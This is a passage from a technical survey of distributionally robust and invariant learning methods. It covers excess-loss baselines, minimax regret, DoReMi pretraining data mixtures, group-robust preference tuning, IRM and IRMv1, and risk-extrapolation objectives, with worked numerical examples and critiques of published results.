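The inner cross-validation matters because choosing a model and scoring it on the same patients would make the baseline too low. The margin guards against a baseline that is too high, which tends to happen in small groups because a model trained on few patients usually does worse than the group's true optimum. Without the margin, the method would neglect the small groups it should protect.

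In the noisy example, if the baseline for A is correct and the one for B is set to $r$, the solution is $c=(3-r)/2$. Setting $r$ to 2.4 instead of 2 gives $c=0.3$ and raises B's risk from 2.25 to 2.49. Setting it to 1.6 gives $c=0.7$ and nearly doubles A's risk, from 0.25 to 0.49. If both baselines are too high by the same amount, the solution stays the same. Konti and colleagues prove in general that only the differences between the groups' baseline errors matter.

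Their results depend on the quality of the baselines. In a survey of 17,005 American adults, they predicted cardiovascular disease after assigning each group a separate set of features, chosen to make the achievable losses differ. Their method had a worst-group loss of 0.590, compared with 0.622 to 0.696 for three competing methods. With the original features, the achievable losses were closer together, and ordinary group DRO on the features that all groups shared did better than their method (0.523 against 0.548). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the method also uses a separate encoder for each group and pulls patients with the same outcome together in a shared representation.

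On heart-disease data from four hospitals, again with separate features, the method's worst-group excess loss was 0.219, higher than its competitors' 0.178 to 0.201. One likely reason is that the margin lowered the baseline for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027, so the method was close to using raw loss there.

Even an accurate baseline depends on what data were collected. Konti and colleagues prove that recording additional tests cannot raise a group's achievable loss, as long as the model can ignore them. Patients at a clinic that orders few tests may therefore have a high baseline, and count as well served because their loss is close to it. Excess loss can show where more training would help, but it can't identify the groups that most need better measurements.

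### When regret selects the worse model

A low baseline can also come from a model that nobody would want to use. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two distributions. Taking their small constant as 0.01, the risks and regrets are:

| Model | Risk on 1 | Risk on 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
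| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects the second model, which is better than the third by 0.01 on one distribution but worse by 0.50 on the other. DRO selects the third, which is arguably the right choice. The problem arises because the first model has zero loss on distribution 1, so regret there is measured against a baseline that no model can approach while doing well on distribution 2.

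Neither method selects the first model, yet removing it changes which model minimax regret selects. The baseline on distribution 1 rises to 0.50, and the largest regret becomes 0.50 for the second model and 0.01 for the third, so minimax regret now selects the third. The choice between two models can therefore depend on another model that is plainly unsuitable. A baseline from a very flexible model trained on one group alone carries this risk, especially if the model has overfitted.

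### Choosing a language model's training text

Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. Oren and colleagues allowed for this in their work on topics by subtracting the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a stronger reference model. Unlike Oren and colleagues, they wanted the group weights themselves, which they used to decide how much text of each kind to include in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

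Their main dataset was The Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from 22 domains such as Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO on the excess loss over the reference model, setting negative differences to zero for each token (a word or part of one). Average the domain weights over the whole run.
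3. Sample text according to those averages and train a model with 8 billion parameters on it in the ordinary way.

The web-crawl domain's share rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of ArXiv papers fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and training the two small models added only 8% to the computation. Perplexity fell in all 22 domains, including those whose share had dropped. Xie and colleagues suggest that this happened because a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text. Accuracy rose less when they used the second model's raw loss instead of its excess loss.

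The reference loss here is not the lowest achievable loss. If the default mixture contains little text from some domain, the reference model does badly there, so the excess loss looks small and the domain may stay neglected. Xie and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, using each round's weights as the next reference mixture. On a second dataset with eight domains, the first round's weights did about as well as equal weights, and the second round's matched a mixture tuned on the evaluation tasks. The results also depend on the choice of small model. With 1 billion parameters, the group DRO model favoured a different web domain and had higher perplexity than an ordinarily trained model in all 22 domains. Its weights still improved the large model.

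Later comparisons have been much less favourable. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of text sources and compared DoReMi with sampling every source equally. The table gives perplexity averaged over the sources (lower is better).

| Sources | Equal sampling | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| GitHub, C4 (web text) | 36.0 | 41.3 |
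| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| ArXiv, books, StackExchange | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| Web crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | 27.1 |

DoReMi's improvements are small, and in two cases it makes results much worse. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the update rule, which raises a domain's weight according to that domain's own excess loss and ignores how training on one domain changes the loss on others. A method for choosing pretraining data should do well on average perplexity, even though DoReMi minimises a different objective.

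Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, tested DoReMi with three reference mixtures on models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax, a simple rule, beat all three, both when text was plentiful and when the model had to reuse it. UniMax spreads training as evenly as possible over the sources while capping how often any text repeats.

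In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found small overall gains for DoReMi over the natural proportions of a seven-source dataset. DoReMi lowered log perplexity from 4.22 to 4.13 when training on 6 billion tokens and from 3.58 to 3.56 when training on 30 billion. In the shorter run, however, it raised log perplexity from 2.64 to 3.42 on GitHub and from 3.55 to 4.00 on Wikipedia. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, rose by about half a point but stayed below 26.1%, where guessing gives 25%.

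None of these three studies repeats the original 8-billion-parameter experiment on The Pile, parts of which are no longer available for copyright reasons. The large gain in that experiment may well be partly due to a poor default mixture. DoReMi has not shown a reliable advantage over simple rules as a general method for choosing pretraining data.

### Preferences and reasoning

After pretraining, developers often tune a language model on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant, and $h$ measures how much tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the largest average loss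 among groups of people, using multiplicative weights as in group DRO. The prompt states which group is asking, so the model can give different groups different answers.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss variant of their method on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions. For each question, the country's most popular answer was the preferred one and a random alternative was the rejected one. Over five runs, the robust method had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the standard one. It moved weight to the two countries where the model had been least accurate before preference tuning. They say the method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

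These methods weight groups by raw loss, so a group could gain weight just because its members disagree with each other. If 90% of a group prefers one answer, no model can have an average DPO loss below 0.33 on that question, and an even split raises the minimum to 0.69. The survey experiment doesn't test this, because it always treats the most popular answer as the preferred one, which removes the disagreement.

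Groups can also be levels of difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematical problems by rewarding correct answers. Their baseline, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above that problem's average. Panaganti and colleagues group problems by how often the model has recently found a correct answer within eight attempts, and they update the groups as the model improves. Prompt-GDRO gives more weight to problems in groups with a high average loss. Rollout-GDRO gives more attempts to groups with a noisier training signal, while keeping the average number of attempts fixed.

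The table shows the relative improvement over the baseline in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The models are three sizes of Qwen3-Base, and the training set has about 14,100 problems.

| Parameters | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

These are gains in overall accuracy, and Rollout-GDRO achieves them by moving computation between problems, without changing the weights of the groups. Prompt-GDRO's loss is also a poor measure of failure. The paper defines each answer's score as its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the spread, so the scores for any problem sum to zero. Before the model's first update on a batch, the loss therefore consists only of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, however often the model solves the problem.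 The gains support adapting training to the model's current ability, but they are weak evidence for minimising the error of the worst group.

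## Invariant risk minimization and why a worst-case objective may miss invariance

Excess risk measures how far a model is from the best achievable fit, but neither excess risk nor raw risk indicates whether the correlations behind that fit will hold in new environments. A shortcut that works in every training environment lowers the risk in all of them, including the worst. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead compares the environments and is designed to keep only the relationships that are the same in each.

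### A shortcut that helps in every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=N(0,s),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,s),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

Each $N(0,s)$ stands for independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A linear model predicts $Y$ as $aX_1+bX_2$. Under squared loss, its risk is

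$$R_s(a,b)=s\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2$$

If the model uses $X_1$ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. If it uses both variables, the best coefficients are $a=1/(s+1)$ and $b=s/(s+1)$, so $b$ is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. The weight on $X_2$ is large because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, while predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ leaves an error variance of 10 or 20.

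| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Risk, $s=10$ | Risk, $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| ERM, equal weights | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Lowest largest risk | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Minimising the largest risk gives the model that is best for the noisier environment, and this model relies on $X_2$ even more than the ERM model does. If a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million regardless of $Y$, the minimax model predicts about 952,000, while the rule that uses $X_1$ alone is unaffected.

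The $X_1$ rule is better only if something like this can happen. If $s$ changes but $X_2$ still measures $Y$, the minimax model's risk is $(s+400)/441$, which is lower than the $X_1$ rule's risk whenever $s$ is above 0.91.

### Invariant predictors

IRM splits a model into a function $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" here also covers regression.) The combination $w\circ\Phi$ is an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is optimal for those features in every environment. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

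$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average label given the features, $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$, is the same in all environments where those features occur. In the example, $X_1$ satisfies the constraint but the pair $(X_1,X_2)$ does not. An empty set of features also satisfies it, since the best constant prediction is zero in both environments. This constant predictor has higher risk, so IRM does not select it.

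### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving this problem directly would require recomputing each environment's best classifier whenever the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal. The obvious measure, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier, can grow as the features approach the right ones. For the features $(X_1,cX_2)$ and the classifier $w=(1,0)$, with $s=10$, the best classifier is $(0.09,\,0.91/c)$. The squared distance is 1.7 at $c=1$ and about 8,300 at $c=0.01$, then drops to zero at $c=0$. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the right features.

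The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ has no such jump. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, the gradient is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In this example, its squared length shrinks in proportion to $c^2$.

A loophole remains. Dividing the features by 10 and multiplying $w$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$. Since the features can absorb any rescaling, $w$ can simply be the number 1, and $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

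$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big\{R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2\Big\}$$

The dummy classifier $w$ stays fixed during training. The gradient shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the environment's risk. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM with equal weight on each environment. In practice, the penalty is computed by multiplying gradients from two separate batches, because squaring one noisy estimate would overestimate the penalty on average.

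For the linear model in the example, the gradient is

$$2\big[s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2\big]$$

It can be zero for both $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. With a large enough $\lambda$, IRMv1 therefore selects the $X_1$ rule. At the ERM solution, the gradient is +0.59 in the quieter environment and −0.59 in the noisier one, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second. Pooling the data hides this because the two gradients cancel. The penalty at the ERM solution is only 0.69, while moving to the $X_1$ rule raises the total risk from 1.9 to 30, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 before the $X_1$ rule scores better.

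### The argument against worst-case training

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that worst-case training cannot find the $X_1$ rule, even with a baseline $r_e$ subtracted from each environment's risk. Their argument has four steps:

1. Minimising the largest $R_e-r_e$ is the same as finding the smallest number $M$ for which some model satisfies $R_e-r_e\le M$ in every training environment.
2. If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet a technical qualification, the solution has mixture weights $q_e$ for which $\sum_e q_e\nabla R_e=0$. It is therefore a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks.
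3. Every such average rewards $X_2$. The risk is linear in $s$, so averaging the two environments gives the risk for some $s$ between 10 and 20, and the best $b$ lies between 0.91 and 0.95.
4. An environment that breaks the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ can make the risk of any model with $b\neq0$ arbitrarily large.

Baselines do not help because they are constants, so they can change only the weights on the environments. For example, subtracting the variance of $Y$ makes the less noisy environment the worst one and moves $b$ from 0.95 to 0.91.

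The argument is sound for this example, but step 2 is less informative about neural networks. The technical qualification is harmless because raising $M$ loosens every constraint at once. Differentiability is more restrictive, since it excludes a loss that counts mistakes, and networks with ReLU activations are not differentiable everywhere. A best model must also exist, but cross-entropy on perfectly separable data can keep falling as the parameters grow. In a network that has fitted all its training data, almost any weighting of the environments satisfies the equation, so the equation does not constrain which features the network uses.

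Stationarity is also weaker than optimality, because a stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point. Step 3 follows for linear regression with squared loss, where every stationary point is a minimum, but it need not follow for non-convex losses. In Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample with two data points, the minimax solution did not minimise any weighted average. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore claim more than they prove when they call robust learning equivalent to minimising a weighted average.

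Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski make a similar point against IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model of the data, the best invariant predictor is always a stationary point of the IRM problem, but they call this result misleading because minimising the objective may produce a different predictor.

Step 3 depends most on which environments are in the training set. Starting from the $X_1$ rule, a small increase in $b$ lowers the risk in both training environments, so no weights can make the two gradients cancel. Suppose a third training environment has $s=20$ and an $X_2$ that is unrelated to $Y$. No model can have a risk below 20 there, and the $X_1$ rule's risk is at most 20 in all three. Minimising the largest risk now selects the $X_1$ rule exactly, while ERM would still give $X_2$ some weight. If the third environment had $s=10$, the minimax model would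 use $X_2$ again, unless the objective subtracted each environment's noise variance.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for squared loss. The invariant predictor minimises the largest risk over all possible environments if the noise variance is constant and the remaining features add no information in at least one environment. Worst-case training and IRM can therefore have the same target. Worst-case training needs an environment that shows the shortcut is unreliable, whereas IRM is designed to infer this from the small difference between 0.91 and 0.95.

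The groups in Waterbirds expose the shortcut because some mixtures of them contain no correlation between bird and background. If the data instead came from two environments, where 80% and 90% of birds match their backgrounds, bird and background would be correlated in every mixture.

### How many environments IRM needs

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are diverse enough and number more than $d-r+d/r$. Here $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the feature map, roughly the number of independent features. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, the guarantee requires more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this condition pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

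Rosenfeld and colleagues give an exact threshold for the number of training environments linear IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label is +1 or −1. Some features have a fixed relation to it, while the averages of $d_e$ environmental features change between environments. Even with unlimited data, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor only if there are more than $d_e$ training environments.

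For example, suppose two environmental features have unit variance, and their averages for label +1 are (1, 0.5) in one training environment and (0.5, 1) in the other, with the signs reversed for label −1. Each feature's relation to the label varies, but their sum has the same relation in both environments, so IRM allows a predictor to use it. The sum alone is 86% accurate. If an invariant feature is 79% accurate, combining it with the sum gives 91%, so IRM selects the combination. In a new environment where the averages for label +1 are (−1, −0.5), the combination is only 36% accurate. A third training environment with averages of (1, 1) would have ruled out the combination.

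In general, each new environment removes one such direction. The three-variable example has a single environmental feature, so two environments suffice there.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of environments required can be much lower in other settings. For the exact IRM problem, almost any two environments identify every invariant predictor if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments' distributions are analytic functions of some parameters (a strong form of smoothness). If the distributions are only continuous in those parameters, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because a relationship that was stable in all of them can begin to change outside their range.

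### Non-linear models far from the training data

With non-linear features, a model can satisfy the IRMv1 penalty almost perfectly without being invariant. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that draws a ball around each training environment's typical examples. Inside the balls it uses only the invariant features, and outside them it makes the same predictions as ERM. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

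$$\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}$$

where $\epsilon>1$ controls the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon=2$, this is about four in a million, so the penalty is tiny and no realistic dataset would reveal the problem. In a distant environment where the correlations reverse strongly enough, the model is wrong on nearly every example. The same construction defeats several related objectives, including V-REx.

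With two training environments and the same settings, the new averages must be about 34 standard deviations from the old ones, or 3.4 per feature if the shift is evenly spread, before the bound guarantees that the model behaves like ERM on 98% of examples. The theorem also shows only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise where each one lies. Still, a penalty that cannot exclude this model gives no guarantee for distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments cover the possible ones, ERM or distributionally robust optimization should do just as well as IRM.

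### Predictors that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that comes from the dummy classifier itself. They reduce Colored MNIST to two binary inputs, the digit's class $X_1$ and its colour $X_2$, each coded as +1 or −1 like the label. In their example, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The exact IRM solution is $0.8X_1$. A calculation by Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, shows that another predictor also has a gradient of zero in both environments:

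$$0.625\,X_1+0.331\,X_2$$

It has a lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it when $\lambda$ is very large. It gives colour more weight than ERM does (0.25).

This predictor is not invariant. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, it outputs 0.29, but the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. When both inputs point to +1, it outputs 0.96, slightly above the true averages. The dummy classifier can only rescale all predictions together, so outputs that are too low for some inputs can cancel those that are too high for others. A flexible classifier that could correct each output separately would reveal the difference between environments.

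If the colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test examples, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. Adding training environments does not help if the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

For squared loss, the failure arises only when the digit agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time (or less than 15%), so it does not occur in the original Colored MNIST, where they agree 75% of the time. All three models also make the same yes-or-no predictions and differ only in their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although their theory implied that IRMv1 would do worse.

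Exact invariance is also fragile with finite data, because random variation makes every correlation differ slightly between environments. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, and with a very large $\lambda$ the solution collapsed to predicting zero for every input. A moderate $\lambda$ leaves room for such noise but also for some use of the shortcut.

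### Pure covariate shift

Under covariate shift, a flexible enough model that fits the average label for each input is already invariant, so ERM and IRM have the same solution with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the two methods also need similar amounts of data. For a choice among a million candidate models and an allowed failure probability of 5%, their bound on the required sample size is about 4% higher for IRM than for ERM, as long as the accuracy requirement rather than the invariance constraint determines the sample size.

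Arjovsky and colleagues accept much of this in the dialogue that ends their paper. When people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between image and label is usually stable, so ERM has a good chance of working. They expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from another source, as when a model must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

IRM has a clear theoretical advantage when a feature is an effect of the label, like $X_2$ in the example, or when a hidden cause affects both. Ahuja and colleagues prove for linear and polynomial models that ERM is biased in these cases however much data it has, while IRM comes within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the right parameters with on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples. But in the polynomial case, the number of environments IRM needs grows as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, so ten inputs and a quadratic relation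 require on the order of 100.

Since Waterbirds is close to covariate shift, this theory gives little reason to prefer IRM there.

### Diverse environments

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much environments differ. Their separation $\gamma$ is, roughly, the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature, once the invariant features are known. In a linear Gaussian model with $k$ invariant dimensions out of $d$, and $m$ environments, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

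$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\gamma^2}$$

Doubling $\gamma$ therefore cuts the data required to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves the data required from each one but leaves the total unchanged. The formula assumes that every spurious direction varies between environments, which requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model. If the environments do not differ in their spurious features, no amount of data is enough.

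In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20%, no better than chance, to 100%. Trying all 4,845 sets of four features required up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can match exhaustive search on some problems, assuming a related search problem is hard. The proof uses specially constructed problems, so ordinary datasets may not be as difficult.

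Their experiments on photographs are less convincing. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Setting | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Strong shared bias | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| | No shared bias | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Waterbirds | Strong shared bias | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| | No shared bias | 84 | 86 | 87 |

The settings without shared bias, which Zhou and colleagues present as more diverse, are also easier for every method, and ERM gains most from removing the bias. On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by seven points in worst-group accuracy even when $\gamma$ was zero, where their theory implies that IRM could learn nothing from the environments. At least part of IRM's advantage there must have another cause.

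### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways: by inserting words that depend on the label, by giving the label and an inserted feature a common cause, and by selecting which texts to include. The strength of each shortcut differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test data. IRMv1's test accuracy was 7 to 58 points higher than ERM's in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type. With inserted words on book reviews, it was 67.2%, compared with 11.7% for ERM. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM.

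These conditions suit IRM well. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which prevents the memorisation seen in the non-linear counterexample. They also designed the environments to vary one known shortcut. IRMv1's test accuracy generally rose as the environments became more different, as the theory predicts.

A more natural test used biographies to predict which of two professions a person has. The person's gender matched the profession's typical gender in 99% of the examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, and never at test. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, accuracy was 8% with ERM and 47% with IRMv1, which is still below chance. The training data include some people whose gender is atypical for their profession, so group DRO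 could have given them extra weight, but the study does not compare group DRO with IRMv1.

In the last experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRMv1, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| No added name | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
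| Name contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

IRMv1 did better only when the name was misleading. A weaker penalty, $\lambda=10$, gave slightly higher accuracy than ERM over all test reviews (74.5% against 73.9%), but the model was more sensitive to misleading names than with $\lambda=100$. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how often names will be misleading in use, which the training environments do not show.

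## Equalising risks: V-REx and MM-REx

IRMv1 compares environments through gradients, but it is simpler to compare their risks. If a model's risk is 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another, it may be relying on something that works less well in the second. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues built a training objective on this idea in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) by relaxing one constraint in group DRO.

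### Negative mixture weights

In group DRO, no mixture weight can be below zero. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) lowers this floor to $q_{\min}$, which may be negative:

$$\max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\;q_e\ge q_{\min}}\;\sum_{e=1}^m q_eR_e(\theta)=(1-mq_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+q_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)$$

The worst mixture gives every environment the minimum weight and adds the remainder, $1-mq_{\min}$, to the environment with the highest risk. At $q_{\min}=0$ the sum on the right is zero, which leaves group DRO. When $q_{\min}$ is negative, every environment except the worst has a negative weight, so the objective improves when the model gets worse in those environments.

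With $q_{\min}=-1$, a model with risks of 0.2 and 1.0 in two environments gets weights of −1 and 2, so its MM-REx objective is 1.8. A model with a risk of 1.0 in both environments scores 1.0, so MM-REx selects it over the first model, even though its risk is not lower in either environment. Group DRO scores the two models equally. In general, the MM-REx objective is at least the largest risk plus $|q_{\min}|$ times the gap between the largest and smallest risks. As $q_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, the score of any model with unequal risks grows without limit, so only models with exactly equal risks have a finite score.

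### The variance penalty

Krueger and colleagues also propose variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which they found simpler, more stable and more effective:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM with equal weight on each environment, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal. If $\bar R$ is the mean risk, the gradient of environment $e$ has weight $1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R)$. For risks of 0.2 and 1.0 and $\beta=5$, the weights are −1 and 3, so V-REx also pushes up the lower risk. Mohri and colleagues' skewness penalty also led to an average plus a multiple of the variance, but only while every weight stayed non-negative, a restriction that V-REx drops. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) extends V-REx to any probability distribution over environments,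 so some environments can count for more than others and there can be infinitely many.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, objected that nobody had derived the variance penalty from a worst case. They allow any weights, positive or negative, within a distance $r$ of equal weights. The risk on the worst of these mixtures is

$$\max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\;\frac1m\sum_e(mq_e-1)^2\le r^2}\;\sum_e q_eR_e=\bar R+r\,\mathrm{SD}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

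A penalty on the standard deviation is therefore a form of robust optimization. Risks of 0.2 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Adding $r$ times the standard deviation to the mean gives 1.0 for $r=1$, as in group DRO, and 1.4 for $r=2$, as in MM-REx with $q_{\min}=-0.5$.

The match with MM-REx is exact for two environments. With three environments and $q_{\min}\le0$, a model with risks of 0, 0 and 1 needs an $r$ twice as large as a model with risks of 0, 1 and 1. Because the risks change during training, no single $r$ reproduces MM-REx. Xie and colleagues call the two methods equivalent in general, but they show only that a matching $r$ exists for one fixed model.

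This form makes the penalty easier to interpret. Xie and colleagues suggest $r=1.96/\sqrt m$, or 1.13 for three environments. If $m$ is large enough for a normal approximation, the objective is then above the average risk over all possible environments with a probability of about 97.5%. Three environments are too few for that approximation. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, instead minimise a chosen quantile of the risk across environments. If the risks follow a normal distribution, the 97.5% quantile is $\bar R+1.96\,\mathrm{SD}$. With this larger penalty, the objective estimates a level that the risk in a single new environment will rarely exceed, which is closer to the purpose of the method.

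### Outside the convex hull

Group DRO guards against ordinary mixtures of the training distributions. These mixtures fill the distributions' convex hull, which is a line segment for two environments and a triangle for three. Affine mixtures, which allow negative weights, extend the segment past its ends or enlarge the triangle.

In Colored MNIST, ordinary mixtures of the training environments cover only the range from 80% to 90% agreement between colour and label. The test environment, with 10% agreement, is the affine mixture with weights 8 and −7, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. The colour rule's MM-REx score is $0.2+0.1|q_{\min}|$. The digit rule's score is 0.25 for any $q_{\min}$, so it has the lower score once $q_{\min}$ is below −0.5. When V-REx is computed from the same error rates, the digit rule has the lower score only if $\beta$ exceeds 80.

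A model with the same risk in every training environment also has that risk on every affine mixture of those environments, because the weights sum to one. These mixtures include the reversed colours, but not changes in other directions, such as rotated digits.

Some affine mixtures are not probability distributions. With $q_{\min}=-7$, MM-REx also guards against the mixture with weights −7 and 8, in which colour agrees with the label 160% of the time and disagrees −60% of the time. Minimising the objective can therefore reduce accuracy in order to protect against an impossible case. Subtracting one convex risk from another can also give a non-convex function, so Sagawa and colleagues' convergence guarantee may not apply.

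### When levelling down pays

Minimising the highest group risk is a different goal from making the risks equal. In the constant-prediction example with noise of variance 2 in group B, the risks are $c^2$ for A and $(1-c)^2+2$ for B. They are equal only at $c=1.5$, which is outside the range between the groups' average answers of 0 and 1.

| Objective | $c$ | Risk on A | Risk on B |
|---|---|---|---|
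| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| MM-REx, $q_{\min}=-0.2$ | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| MM-REx, $q_{\min}\le-0.5$ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Exact equality gives both groups a higher risk than group DRO does. Compared with equal weights, it makes A's risk nine times as high without lowering B's. V-REx reaches the group DRO solution at $\beta=2$, and any further increase in $\beta$ raises both groups' risks.

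This is levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that strict egalitarians accept it because they value equality for its own sake. Krueger and colleagues instead treat equal risks as a means of doing well in new environments, so for them levelling down is justified only if it helps there.

This example has no such benefit. The prediction 1.5 is optimal for a mixture with weights of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A. All of A's answers are 0, so this mixture gives the answer 0 a negative probability unless at least a third of B's answers are also 0. The model also has no spurious feature to drop. The gap between the risks comes largely from noise, and the model can close it only by predicting badly.

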